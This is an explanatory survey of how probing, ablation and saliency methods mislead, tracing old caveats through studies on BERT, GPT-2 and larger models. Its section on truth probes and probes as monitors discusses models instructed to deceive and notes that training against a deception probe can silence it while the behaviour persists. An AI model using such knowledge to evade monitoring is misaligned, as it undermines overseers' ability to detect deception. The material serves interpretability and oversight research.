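# Known pitfalls of neural network analysis methods that were relearned on transformers

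## What do probes, ablations and saliency maps measure?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Many of its tools are older than the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Researchers trained probes on word embeddings and recurrent networks, drew saliency maps for image classifiers, and removed parts of networks to see what changed. They also learned how each method can mislead. Researchers who later applied these methods to transformers did not always take those lessons into account, and they demonstrated several of the same failures again. Which failures recurred depends on what each method measures and on the kind of network.

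### Layers, activations and the transformer

A neural network computes its output in layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function (such as setting negative values to zero) and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training data, and the weights stay fixed afterwards. The numbers the network computes internally for a given input are called activations, and they change with the input.

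Architectures differ mainly in how they move information. A convolutional network slides small filters over an image. A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time and carries a hidden state forward. The transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps a separate vector for every token (a word or a piece of one). In text-generating models, each position can take information directly from all earlier positions.

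That vector is the residual stream: a running total at each position, to which every layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out normalisation:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

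Here Attn is the attention block, which moves information between positions, and MLP is a small feedforward network that works on each position separately. Unrolling the formula shows that the final vector is the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks. A last matrix turns this vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher can work out how much each block contributes directly to a given token's score. Deleting a block is also easy, because the later layers still receive a stream with only that block's term missing.

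An attention block has several attention heads that work in parallel. For position $i$, a head computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The weights sum to one, and each depends on how well a "query" vector from position $i$ matches a "key" vector from position $j$. The head then adds $\sum_j a_{ij} W h_j$ to the stream, where $W$ is a learned matrix. The weights are easy to plot, and some researchers have treated them as explanations in themselves, which others soon disputed.

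Layer normalisation is the remaining piece, and it complicates the tidy picture of a sum. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe it, modern models normalise the stream before each block:

$$\mathrm{LN}(z) = \frac{z - \mu(z)}{\sigma(z)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of the vector $z$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Some models, such as Llama 2, use a variant that doesn't subtract the mean. Analysts often simplify by holding $\sigma$ constant, which makes the operation a linear map plus an offset. But $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector, so intervening on one component also changes the scale of the others. For example, removing a component that supplied much of the vector's spread shrinks $\sigma$,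 and every remaining contribution then reaches the next block larger than before.

### The three measurements

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property $z$ from a network's activations $h$:

$$\hat{z} = g(h)$$

Probing tests whether a classifier $g$ of the chosen kind can predict $z$ from $h$. Often $g$ is linear, a single matrix followed by a softmax. The researcher runs the network on labelled inputs, stores the activations at one layer, and trains $g$ to predict the labels from the activations while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then reports accuracy on pairs of activation and label held back from training. If the accuracy is high, the property is decodable. The network and the probe have different tasks. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) gives the example of a network that rates the sentiment of a text and a probe that predicts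 parts of speech from its activations.

A probing result is hard to interpret without a comparison. Belinkov asks whether a hypothetical result of 87.8 is high or low. The number depends on the probe and the probe's dataset as well as on the network and its training data. One possible comparison is an untrained-network baseline, which is the same analysis run on the same architecture with random weights. Another is a control task, which has arbitrary labels that a probe can match only by memorising them.

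An ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation $h$ with some other value $h'$. Its effect is the change in the output:

$$E = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x;\, h \leftarrow h')\big)$$

In the formula, $f(x)$ is the network's output on input $x$, and $M$ turns that output into a single number, commonly the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. An ablation measures how much the output on $x$ depends on the component having the value $h$ rather than $h'$. The choice of $h'$ matters a lot, and researchers make it in different ways. They may set it to zero, to the component's average over many inputs, or to its value on a run with added noise. They may also copy it from a run on a different input, which is called activation patching. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, copying one feedforward block's output from a run on "Paris is in" into a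 run on "Rome is in" changes the model's answer from "Italy" to "France".

Copying a component's value from an altered input into a normal run tests whether its usual value is needed for the answer, while copying the usual value into the altered run tests whether it is enough to restore the answer. A component can pass either test and fail the other. A replacement value such as zero may also be an off-distribution activation, an internal state that the network never produces on ordinary inputs. Part of $E$ may then be due to how unusual the replacement is.

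A saliency map gives each part of an input a score that is meant to show how much that part mattered to the output. The simplest score is the size of a gradient:

$$s_i = \left| \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) motivates gradient saliency maps with a linear classifier, whose score for class $c$ is $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$. The size of each entry of $w$ shows how important the matching pixel is. Close to any given image, a linear function approximates a deep network's nonlinear score, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of $S_c$ at that image. One backward pass computes all of them. For a colour image, the paper uses the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. A gradient map therefore shows which pixels would move the class score most if they changed very slightly.

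The gradient measures how sensitive the class score is to a small change in each pixel, which is narrower than how much the classification depends on that pixel. If the score has levelled off, a pixel may have a gradient near zero even though erasing it would change the result. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) instead covered part of the image and recorded how the classifier's output changed, which is an ablation of the input. A text token cannot change by a small amount, so researchers differentiate with respect to the entries of its embedding vector and combine the results into one number per token. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the embedding, which turns the measure of sensitivity into an estimate of the token's contribution.

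### Present, used, learned

People describe results from all three methods in similar words, saying that the network "encodes", "relies on" or "has learned" a property. These words cover separate claims. One is that information about the property is present in the activations. Another is that the network uses that information to produce its output. A third is that the explanation reflects something the network learned, rather than something true of any network with the same architecture or of the input alone.

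A probe can find information that a network does not use. For example, suppose a network takes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, stores them as activations $h_1 = a$ and $h_2 = b$, and outputs $y = h_1$. A probe on the activations predicts $b$ without error, but ablating $h_2$ by setting it to zero does not change $y$, and a gradient-based saliency map assigns $b$ a value of zero because the gradient of $y$ with respect to $b$ is zero.

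The same network could instead be untrained, with arbitrary weights, say $h_1 = 0.6a + 0.8b$, $h_2 = 0.8a - 0.6b$ and $y = 0.5h_1 + 0.5h_2$. A linear probe recovers $b$ perfectly, as $0.8h_1 - 0.6h_2$. Zeroing $h_1$ changes the output whenever $h_1$ is not already zero. Because $y$ equals $0.7a + 0.1b$, a saliency map scores $a$ seven times as high as $b$. These results all correctly describe the network's arithmetic, but to attribute any of them to learning, a researcher would have to show that a trained network gives a different result from an untrained one.

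The literature's most discussed gap is between a network encoding a property and using it. Belinkov observes that probing separates the classifier from the network's own task, and that early work largely assumed the network used whatever the probe found. In a table of proper and improper uses, Barez and colleagues state that probing can establish that a property is encoded, compare layers or suggest hypotheses for causal tests, but cannot show that the model uses the property. They also reject inferring from a probe's low accuracy that the property is absent, since a more expressive probe might have succeeded.

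It is only roughly true that probes measure presence and ablations measure use. Ablating a whole activation vector removes everything in it, so a large effect shows that the output depended on the vector but not which of its contents was responsible. To connect the effect with a property $z$, a researcher has to change only the part of $h$ that carries $z$, for instance by subtracting the direction that a linear probe has found. Even then, the removal may be incomplete or may damage other information. A null effect also doesn't prove that the network doesn't use $z$, because another pathway may supply the same information.

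### When a pitfall counts as relearned

A caveat, in what follows, is a documented condition under which a method's result does not support the conclusion that people usually draw from it. That an old caveat resembles a new finding is weak evidence that anyone relearned anything. Barez and colleagues remark that debates over attention weights echo earlier discussions of saliency maps, and an echo can have many causes. A failure counts here as a relearned pitfall only if:

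1. someone documented it earlier, on older networks or in another science;
2. researchers then used the method on transformers without the control that would have exposed it;
3. someone later showed that the failure occurs there.

Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) offer general support for the middle condition. In their conference tutorial, *Transformer-specific Interpretability*, they write that researchers "swiftly adapted" probing, occlusion and feature attribution from earlier architectures, and that the shortcomings of such general-purpose techniques on transformers were becoming more apparent. These specialists were presenting rival methods built for transformers, and they did not count how many studies omitted each control. Their judgement makes the pattern plausible, but each pitfall still needs its own evidence.

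In a case that passes the test, researchers may have ignored the old caveat, rediscovered it or knowingly extended it. If they ignored it, they ran no control for it even though it was available, perhaps in the very papers they cited for the method. If they rediscovered it, they derived it again with no sign of knowing the earlier version. If they extended it, they cited the old result and checked whether it holds on the new architecture. Knowing extension is ordinary good practice, and it would be unfair to the researchers who did it to group it with neglect. More than one label can apply to the same case at different stages, since a whole line of studies may ignore a caveat before someone extends it in a careful paper.

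Dates decide much of this. The main ones, drawn largely from the histories in Belinkov and in Barez and colleagues, are these:

- **1991:** Elman analyses the hidden states of a simple recurrent network as it processes sentences word by word.
- **2010:** Baehrens and colleagues publish a gradient technique for explaining single classifications, which Simonyan and colleagues later credit as similar to theirs.
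- **2013:** Zeiler and Fergus cover parts of images in November; the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues follow in December.
- **2015–2016:** Köhn, and separately Gupta and colleagues, train classifiers on word embeddings. Others extend the idea to recurrent translation systems, and Alain and Bengio propose it for vision models.
- **2017:** Vaswani and colleagues introduce the transformer.
- **2018:** Several groups compare probes with the same probes on randomised networks. Adebayo and colleagues test whether saliency maps depend on a model's parameters.
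- **2019:** Devlin and colleagues publish BERT, the transformer on which much later probing concentrates. Hewitt and Liang propose control tasks. Michel and colleagues, among others, remove attention heads from transformers.
- **2020–2023:** Activation patching spreads through work on language models, including searches for circuits, the subsets of components that researchers claim carry out a particular behaviour.
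- **2024:** Researchers apply sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set, to models with billions of parameters.

Randomised baselines and control tasks for probes came after the transformer was introduced in 2017, at about the time researchers began probing BERT. That year therefore doesn't cleanly separate old warnings from new uses, and whether a warning counts as earlier depends on the date of the study that lacked the baseline or control task.

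## Does a successful probe show that the network uses what it reads?

Take again the toy network that stores two numbers, $h = (x_1, x_2)$, and ignores the second, but let it output only the sign of the first:

$$y = \operatorname{sign}(h_1)$$

A probe still reads $x_2$ perfectly, and changing $h_2$ still leaves $y$ as it was.

Neuroscientists warned of the same problem in brain decoding before transformers existed. In *Is Neuroimaging Measuring Information in the Brain?* (2016), de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues pointed out that the rest of the brain may not be able to use a pattern that an experimenter can decode from a scan.

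The toy network proves only that a probe can decode information that the network doesn't use. Whether this also happens in networks that people train in practice is an empirical question, but there is some reason to expect it. A network computes its activations from the input, and the usual training objective penalises wrong outputs but doesn't penalise the network for keeping information it doesn't use.

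### Evidence from recurrent networks

Some early evidence came from Zhang and Bowman's (2018) *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, a study meant to compare how much grammar recurrent networks learn from different training tasks. They used LSTMs, which have gates that control what the hidden state keeps. Their probes predicted parts of speech (45 tags) and "supertags", 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. As a baseline, they ran the same probes on an LSTM with random weights. When the probes had all the labelled data, about 50,000 sentences, the untrained network came within 3 points of the best trained one on parts of speech and within 8 on supertags.

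The gap widened when the probes had less data. With 1% of the sentences, the best trained network lost 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags, while the untrained one fell below every trained network and below a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were memorising. The hidden state of a random LSTM is a scrambled but fairly complete record of the recent words, and a probe with 1,000 hidden units and plenty of examples can learn which arrangements of words go with which tags. The two tested this by training probes to identify the neighbouring words, and the untrained network did better than all the trained ones.

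These results concern what a network has learned, which may differ from what it uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) came closer to testing use by deliberately making a property useless. Their models read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. They kept only the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. A model trained on these pairs gains nothing by representing tense, because tense never varies. They then froze the model's sentence encoder and trained a probe on sentences in both tenses.

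The probe recovered tense 78 to 83% of the time, depending on the encoder, compared with 50% for guessing. For encoders trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs, the range was 80 to 83%. Results were similar for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object. Memorised vocabulary cannot explain the scores, because the words that signal the property in the probe's training sentences did not occur in its test sentences. However, the past-tense pairs probably included some present-tense examples, because a parser chose them and its labels agreed with the benchmark's on only about 89% of sentences.

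Most of the tense information seems to have come from the word embeddings, which the models had inherited from earlier training on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues trained models on the ordinary task from random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from between 75 and 84% to between 60 and 63%. The probe had largely been measuring the product of earlier training, which the later task created no pressure to erase. A transformer pretrained on text and then adapted to a narrow task inherits far more than word embeddings, so the problem is probably at least as bad there. Ravichander and colleagues did not test this and leave transformers to future work in a footnote, but they maintain that their study is evidence on its own that probing accuracy does not track importance to the task.

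### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe is itself a trained model, and it may have learned the task rather than read the answer off the activations. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed control tasks. For every word $v$ in the vocabulary they drew one tag $C(v)$ at random and attached it to each occurrence of that word, whatever the context:

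$$f_{\text{control}}(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \big(C(x_1), \dots, C(x_T)\big)$$

A probe can match these tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If selectivity is low, the probe could have reached its accuracy on the real task largely by memorising.

They ran the comparison on ELMo, a recurrent language model. The figures below are for part-of-speech probes on its first layer.

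| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes can't be told apart by accuracy alone. On a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on arbitrary labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%). Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may reflect easier access to word identity.

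Researchers soon objected to control tasks, partly on practical grounds. Control tasks suit properties of single words, but Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence. Others rejected the preference for weak probes that control tasks encourage. Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that researchers who want to know how much information the activations hold should use the most powerful probe available. In the same year, Voita and Titov proposed measuring a probe's complexity together with its accuracy, as the length of the code needed to transmit the labels given the activations.

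A more damaging objection, from work on a transformer, is that accuracy on a control task depends on the network as well as the probe. Control tasks assume that random labels have nothing to do with the network, so that accuracy on them measures the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) ran the same control task on GPT-2 and on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The scores should have matched if the assumption held, but a probe with hidden layers scored 69.6% on the trained model and 45.7% on the random one. To memorise a tag for each word, a probe has to identify the word from the activations, which is easier with some networks than others.

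Their own alternative to a probe was to give GPT-2 the question as a prompt and train only a short prefix of vectors in front of it. Prompting had the worst selectivity of their three methods, at 19.8 against 24.4 for the hidden-layer probe and 40.8 for the linear one. It looked the best on the network with random weights, because its accuracy there (13.1%) was barely higher than that of always guessing the most common tag (12.6%). The two controls were designed to catch the same fault but gave opposite rankings for prompting, although both ranked the linear probe above the hidden-layer one.

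The same experiments include an untrained transformer as a baseline. On parts of speech, ordinary probes reached 39 to 48% on the random GPT-2 and 90 to 94% on the trained one. Probes can therefore extract a good deal from random weights, but the gap between random and trained networks is much larger than the one Zhang and Bowman found in LSTMs, where the two nearly tied. Architecture may not explain this difference, because Li and colleagues also used another dataset and trained each probe for a single pass over the data, which leaves less room for memorising.

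These checks do not test whether the network uses the information a probe finds. In the network that outputs the sign of $x_1$, a linear probe for $x_2$ succeeds without memorising, and it would also beat an untrained-network baseline if training had put $x_2$ in the representation, even though $x_2$ would still have no effect on the output.

### Removing a property from BERT

To find out whether a network depends on a property, one can delete the property and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words from their context. Their procedure starts as ordinary probing does, with a linear classifier for the property. It then removes the direction the classifier relies on. For a single direction $w$ of length one, the edited activation is

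$$h' = h - (w^\top h)\,w$$

A new classifier trained on the edited activations can usually still predict the property, so the procedure removes that classifier's directions too. It repeats this until no linear classifier is more than one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most frequent label. The edited activations then go into BERT's word-prediction layer. Each run has two controls. One removes the same number of random directions, to measure how much damage comes from deleting any directions at all. The other supplies the true labels as extra inputs and retrains the word-prediction layer, to test whether the missing property accounts for the damage.

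The table shows results for BERT's last layer, with the word to be predicted left visible. Before any removal, word-prediction accuracy was about 94%.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.00 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.50 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.34 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
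| Named entities | 93.53 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Phrase starts | 85.12 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| Phrase ends | 83.09 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

Phrase boundaries are the counterpart of $x_2$ in the toy network, since a probe finds them easily and deleting them does no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy showed no correlation with the damage from removal, though six points would hardly be enough to establish one. Deleting phrase boundaries was also harmless only at the end of the network. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word and deleted them from the middle layers, predictions got worse, so BERT may well use phrase boundaries earlier and merely carry them to the end.

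This case meets the conditions for a relearned pitfall. The objection was already on record in neuroscience, and in 2018 Giulianelli and colleagues had intervened on the activations of an LSTM. A year later, in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney and colleagues assigned stages of language processing to particular layers according to where probes could extract each property, and placed parts of speech in the early layers. Elazar and colleagues found that when the word was visible, deleting part-of-speech information hurt prediction far more in the upper layers, with a loss of 41 points at layer 11. When the word was hidden, layer 3 and its neighbours mattered most, along with layer 12, so the earlier account was not simply wrong. The two teams also used BERT models of different sizes. Elazar and colleagues cite both Ravichander and colleagues and Hewitt and Liang, so their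 paper knowingly extends earlier work.

A serious weakness of their method is that it can remove nearly all of the representation. Removing dependency labels took up to 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random also ruins prediction. In the runs with hidden words, the method removed 820 directions, more than the space has dimensions, and accuracy was 4.67% after both the real and the random deletion. Since both deletions ruined the model's predictions, we can't learn anything about dependency labels by comparing them.

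Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the six experiments, and the original method did worse than before. Removing random directions did more damage than removing the real ones for both dependency labels and fine parts of speech, so by the method's own rule, those two runs give no evidence that BERT uses the property. They then tried two gentler methods, mean projection and LEACE. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average activation of all other classes to the average of that class. LEACE removes everything a linear classifier could use while disturbing the activations less. With these methods, random deletion lowered performance by at most half a point, while deleting dependency labels lowered it by 7 to 15 points and deleting fine parts of speech by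 23 to 29.

The claim that BERT uses grammatical information therefore still holds, but the effects are much smaller than the original 87 and 82 points. The claim about phrase boundaries has not been tested with the better methods, because the data for those experiments was no longer available. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also counted 125 papers since 2024 that cite the original deletion technique and mention neither replacement. Some of those papers may only cite the technique, but at least some used it.

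A separate problem arises even when the deletion is small. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can rely on the wrong feature when the right one is present and sufficient. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ tend to agree in the data used to train a probe for $x_2$. The direction $(0, 1)$ would do the job perfectly, but the probe may settle on $w = (0.6,\ 0.8)$. Deleting that direction turns the first activation into

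$$h'_1 = 0.64\,x_1 - 0.48\,x_2$$

For the input $(1, 2)$ this gives $-0.32$, so the output flips from positive to negative. The network has never used $x_2$, but an analyst who saw that deleting "$x_2$" changed the output would conclude that it had.

Kumar and colleagues' proof concerns classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. If the correlated feature helps to separate those nearest examples, giving it some weight increases the distance, even though accuracy is already 100%. The proof assumes two classes and activations that store the two features in separate entries, which makes the probe's task easier than it is in real networks. Kumar and colleagues name amnesic probing as a method that has the same flaw.

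Better deletion methods do not solve this problem. Removing every linear trace of $x_2$ makes the average activation the same for every value of $x_2$. If $x_1$ is correlated with $x_2$, the method must therefore have altered $x_1$ too. Deleting random directions as a control will not expose this error, because in a space of 768 dimensions they rarely point along $x_1$. A better check is to give the network the true labels for $x_2$ after the deletion, since this restores $x_2$ but not $x_1$. Elazar and colleagues did this, and in most cases accuracy recovered fully. But the check involves retraining, and adding the labels to an undamaged BERT already raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so accuracy can recover despite some damage to $x_1$.

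### Truth probes in large language models

With larger models, researchers turned from grammar to properties such as whether a statement is true or whether the model is deceiving its user. Whether the model uses the information a probe reads became more important, because people wanted to know what the model "believes". Labeling the data also became harder, at least where the model might contain information that the labelers lacked.

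Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues proposed in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), does without labels. It turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, $x^+$ with the answer "yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "no", and looks for a probe $p$ that behaves as a truth value should. One statement should come out true and the other false, and the probe should be confident:

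$$L = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

But many features besides truth behave this way. Suppose a feature $z$ is 0 or 1 for each question, such as whether the question contains an even number of words. A probe with $p(x^+) = z$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - z$ makes both terms zero for every question, so it does as well as one that detects truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved this in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) and showed that it matters in practice. When they appended one of two irrelevant words at random to the text, the search tended to find a probe for which word had been added. Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), found that truth probes, including ones trained with labels, did poorly on negated versions of statements they had handled well.

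Unlike the probe for phrase boundaries, such a probe does not identify the property it is named for, so it is premature to ask whether the model uses that property. To handle negation, Bürger and colleagues (2024) later fitted the truth of a statement and its grammatical polarity together and kept only the part for truth. Long and colleagues (2025) applied that probe to models instructed to answer truthfully, neutrally or deceptively. They could predict the models' True or False answers in all three conditions, and found that the representations of truth shifted when the models were instructed to deceive.

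Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether what the same probe reads has a causal effect. They worked with one layer of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to deceive. The probe gave the true statement a higher score than the false one in 98% of pairs. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features by how closely each one's direction $d_i$ matches the probe's direction $w$, measured as $|w^\top d_i|$, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for True over False is to each feature. The overlap between the two rankings was small, though well above chance, with 2 of the top 16 features and 22 of the top 200 appearing in both.

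They then deleted sets of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Deleting 16 of the features on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. But deleting the probe-only features shifted the probe's score about five times as much as deleting the shared ones. The model still produced well-formed answers throughout, so the flips do not come from a general breakdown.

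The contrast between 27% and 6% is the most favourable one. Choosing the features on one half of the statements and testing on the other narrowed the gap to under four points, with shared features flipping 12.2% of answers, probe-only features 8.5% and random features still 1%. Deleting the probe's whole direction flipped 18%, so the direction does have a causal effect, which complicates the paper's title. But a feature's importance for the model can't be inferred from its alignment with the probe. A third way of choosing features, which also took into account how strongly each one is active, flipped 17.6% with only 16 features. In one run of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from True to False and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the flips were not a return to honesty.

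### Mismatches in both directions

A probe can also miss information that the network uses. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count from one to ten black shapes on a grid until it made no errors. A vision transformer keeps one vector for each patch of the image and one for a separate summary token, from which it produces its answer. Huang and Chang ran linear probes for the count on these vectors at every layer, and also copied vectors from one image's run into another's.

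In the middle layers, probes on the patches that contained shapes recovered the count poorly. Yet copying such a patch from an image with two shapes into an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the same shape was in the same place in both images. In the final layers, probes on the shape patches were over 90% accurate, but copying those patches did not change the answer. Probes on the summary token reached 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying that token affected the answer only in the last layers.

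The second half of this result is partly due to the network's architecture. The answer comes from the summary token, so nothing stored at other patches after the last layer can reach the output, however well a probe reads it. This trained network does contain an $x_2$. The weak probe score in the first half does not mean that little information was present, because the probe had to name the exact count out of ten, and moving the answer by one takes less information. In a test with three shapes, copying one patch into an image with a single shape raised the answer only to 2, which is consistent with the patches holding a rough count. A nonlinear probe might have found more, but Huang and Chang did not try one. Their evidence comes from one trained network and 20 pairs of images.

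In other cases, what a probe can decode also affects the network's behavior. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied models trained on both images and text. In each model, they took the direction from the average image activation to the average text activation and deleted it while the model solved text-only problems. In Chameleon-7B, deleting it at the fifth layer cut accuracy on a navigation task by 27.6 points and slightly improved accuracy on a logical expressions task. Deleting any of 101 random directions had no comparable effect. The probe for this direction was most accurate at the layer where deletion had the largest effect, so probe accuracy would have been a good guide to where to intervene.

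The same study found the opposite in BAGEL, a model with separate routes for understanding and generating images. On the understanding route, a probe using only the image-text direction was 73% accurate, clearly better than with random directions, but deleting that direction did not selectively harm spatial tasks. Zhang and colleagues note that information spread over many directions can survive the loss of one. When they deleted more directions at once, performance fell on every kind of task. They conclude that the spatial information on that route is entangled with general ability rather than unused.

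Successful probing and actual use by the network may coincide more often than the critical literature suggests. Belinkov reports that Lovering and colleagues (2021) found that the easier a property is to extract, measured by description length, the more consistent a model's predictions are with it. People who set out to test probing have an interest in the cases where it fails, and no one has counted how many probes in a representative sample read something the network uses. A successful probe is some evidence of use, but its strength in any given case is unknown until someone intervenes on the network.

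### Probes as monitors

A defender of probes can reply that much of this does not matter if the goal is an alarm for deceptive answers. The alarm only has to go off at the right times, just as a smoke detector works even though smoke does not cause fire. Reading $x_2$ is fine for that purpose, whether or not the network uses it.

The reply is correct but limited, and it fits the most ambitious recent work. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on several kinds of deceptive behaviour. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary chat responses raised a false alarm, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. They considered this promising for monitoring but insufficient as a robust defence. Even a 1% false alarm rate can be a burden. If one response in a thousand is deceptive,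 the probe will raise about ten false alarms for every true one.

A monitor needs to be accurate under conditions that differ from those of its training, even if what it reads plays no causal role in the network. Kumar and colleagues' result matters here because a probe that relies on a correlated feature keeps its score for as long as the correlation lasts, so no test on similar data will reveal the dependence. Tiwari and colleagues cite work by Sahoo and colleagues (2026) in which highly accurate probes exploited the format of the task. Tiwari and colleagues also trained their own truth probes by logistic regression, varying only a setting that penalises large weights. Accuracy on the training data stayed between 98 and 100%, but the 30 features with the largest weights changed almost completely. The overlap between the extreme settings was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means identical lists.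 Equally accurate probes may therefore rely on quite different features, and may give different results on new data.

Evaluators can test whether a probe relies on a correlated feature by holding out whole types of situation rather than random examples, and by using negated statements or altered formats to break likely correlations. They should also test a deception probe on honest responses that discuss deception, because otherwise they couldn't tell a probe that detects the topic from one that detects the behaviour.

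A monitor's causal role does matter in one case, when developers train a model not to trigger the probe. Training will favour whatever change achieves this with the least loss of performance, and altering a direction that does not affect the output causes no loss. The probe would then stop raising alarms while the behaviour stayed the same. The less the network's output depends on what the probe reads, the easier this becomes.

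## What does an ablation test when it feeds the network a value it never produces?

An ablation can test whether a network uses the information a probe decodes, but the output may change because the replacement value is unusual rather than because the original is missing.

Suppose an activation $h$ is $+1$ on half of all inputs and $-1$ on the other half, and the next layer computes $h^2$. The result is 1 whichever value $h$ takes. Setting $h$ to zero changes the result to 0, which makes the activation look essential. Mean ablation does the same because the mean of $h$ is also zero. Resampling replaces $h$ with its value from a run on another input, which is always $+1$ or $-1$, so the result stays at 1 and the activation looks irrelevant.

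The effect of zeroing $h$ also depends on how the next layer responds to a value that ordinary inputs never produce. A next layer that computed $2 - h^2$, or one that ignored $h$ and always returned 1, would behave the same on every ordinary input. But with $h$ set to zero, the $2 - h^2$ layer would return 2, while the constant layer would still return 1. All these layers have the same training loss, so the loss gives no reason to expect one rather than another.

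### Earlier warnings about deleted inputs

Researchers first documented this problem for inputs. To test a saliency map, they used to erase the pixels it ranked highest and measure how far the classifier's accuracy fell. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) objected that an image with erased pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so accuracy might fall because the image looks unfamiliar. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a standard convolutional network dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and most of the original drop came from their unfamiliar look.

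Their remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), erases the top-ranked pixels from both the training and test images, trains a new network from scratch, and measures its accuracy. By this standard, three common ways of ranking pixels, including plain gradients, did no better than a random ranking.

Retraining removes the artefact but also changes the question. Hooker and colleagues illustrate ROAR with artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features carry the signal $z$, while all 16 share a much larger noise term $\eta$:

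$$x = \tfrac{1}{10}\,a z + d\,\eta + \tfrac{1}{10}\,\epsilon$$

Hooker and colleagues erased the 12 features without signal before the four informative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they count as an error in the older test. With retraining, it held until they began erasing the informative features. But a linear model fitted to these data uses the 12 features to subtract their noise from the other four, and erasing them lets the noise back in. The older test was therefore right that this model relied on them, while ROAR correctly measured how well a new model could do without them. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model isn't the one whose explanation they are testing. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that ROAR's scores are persistently biased towards blurry maps.

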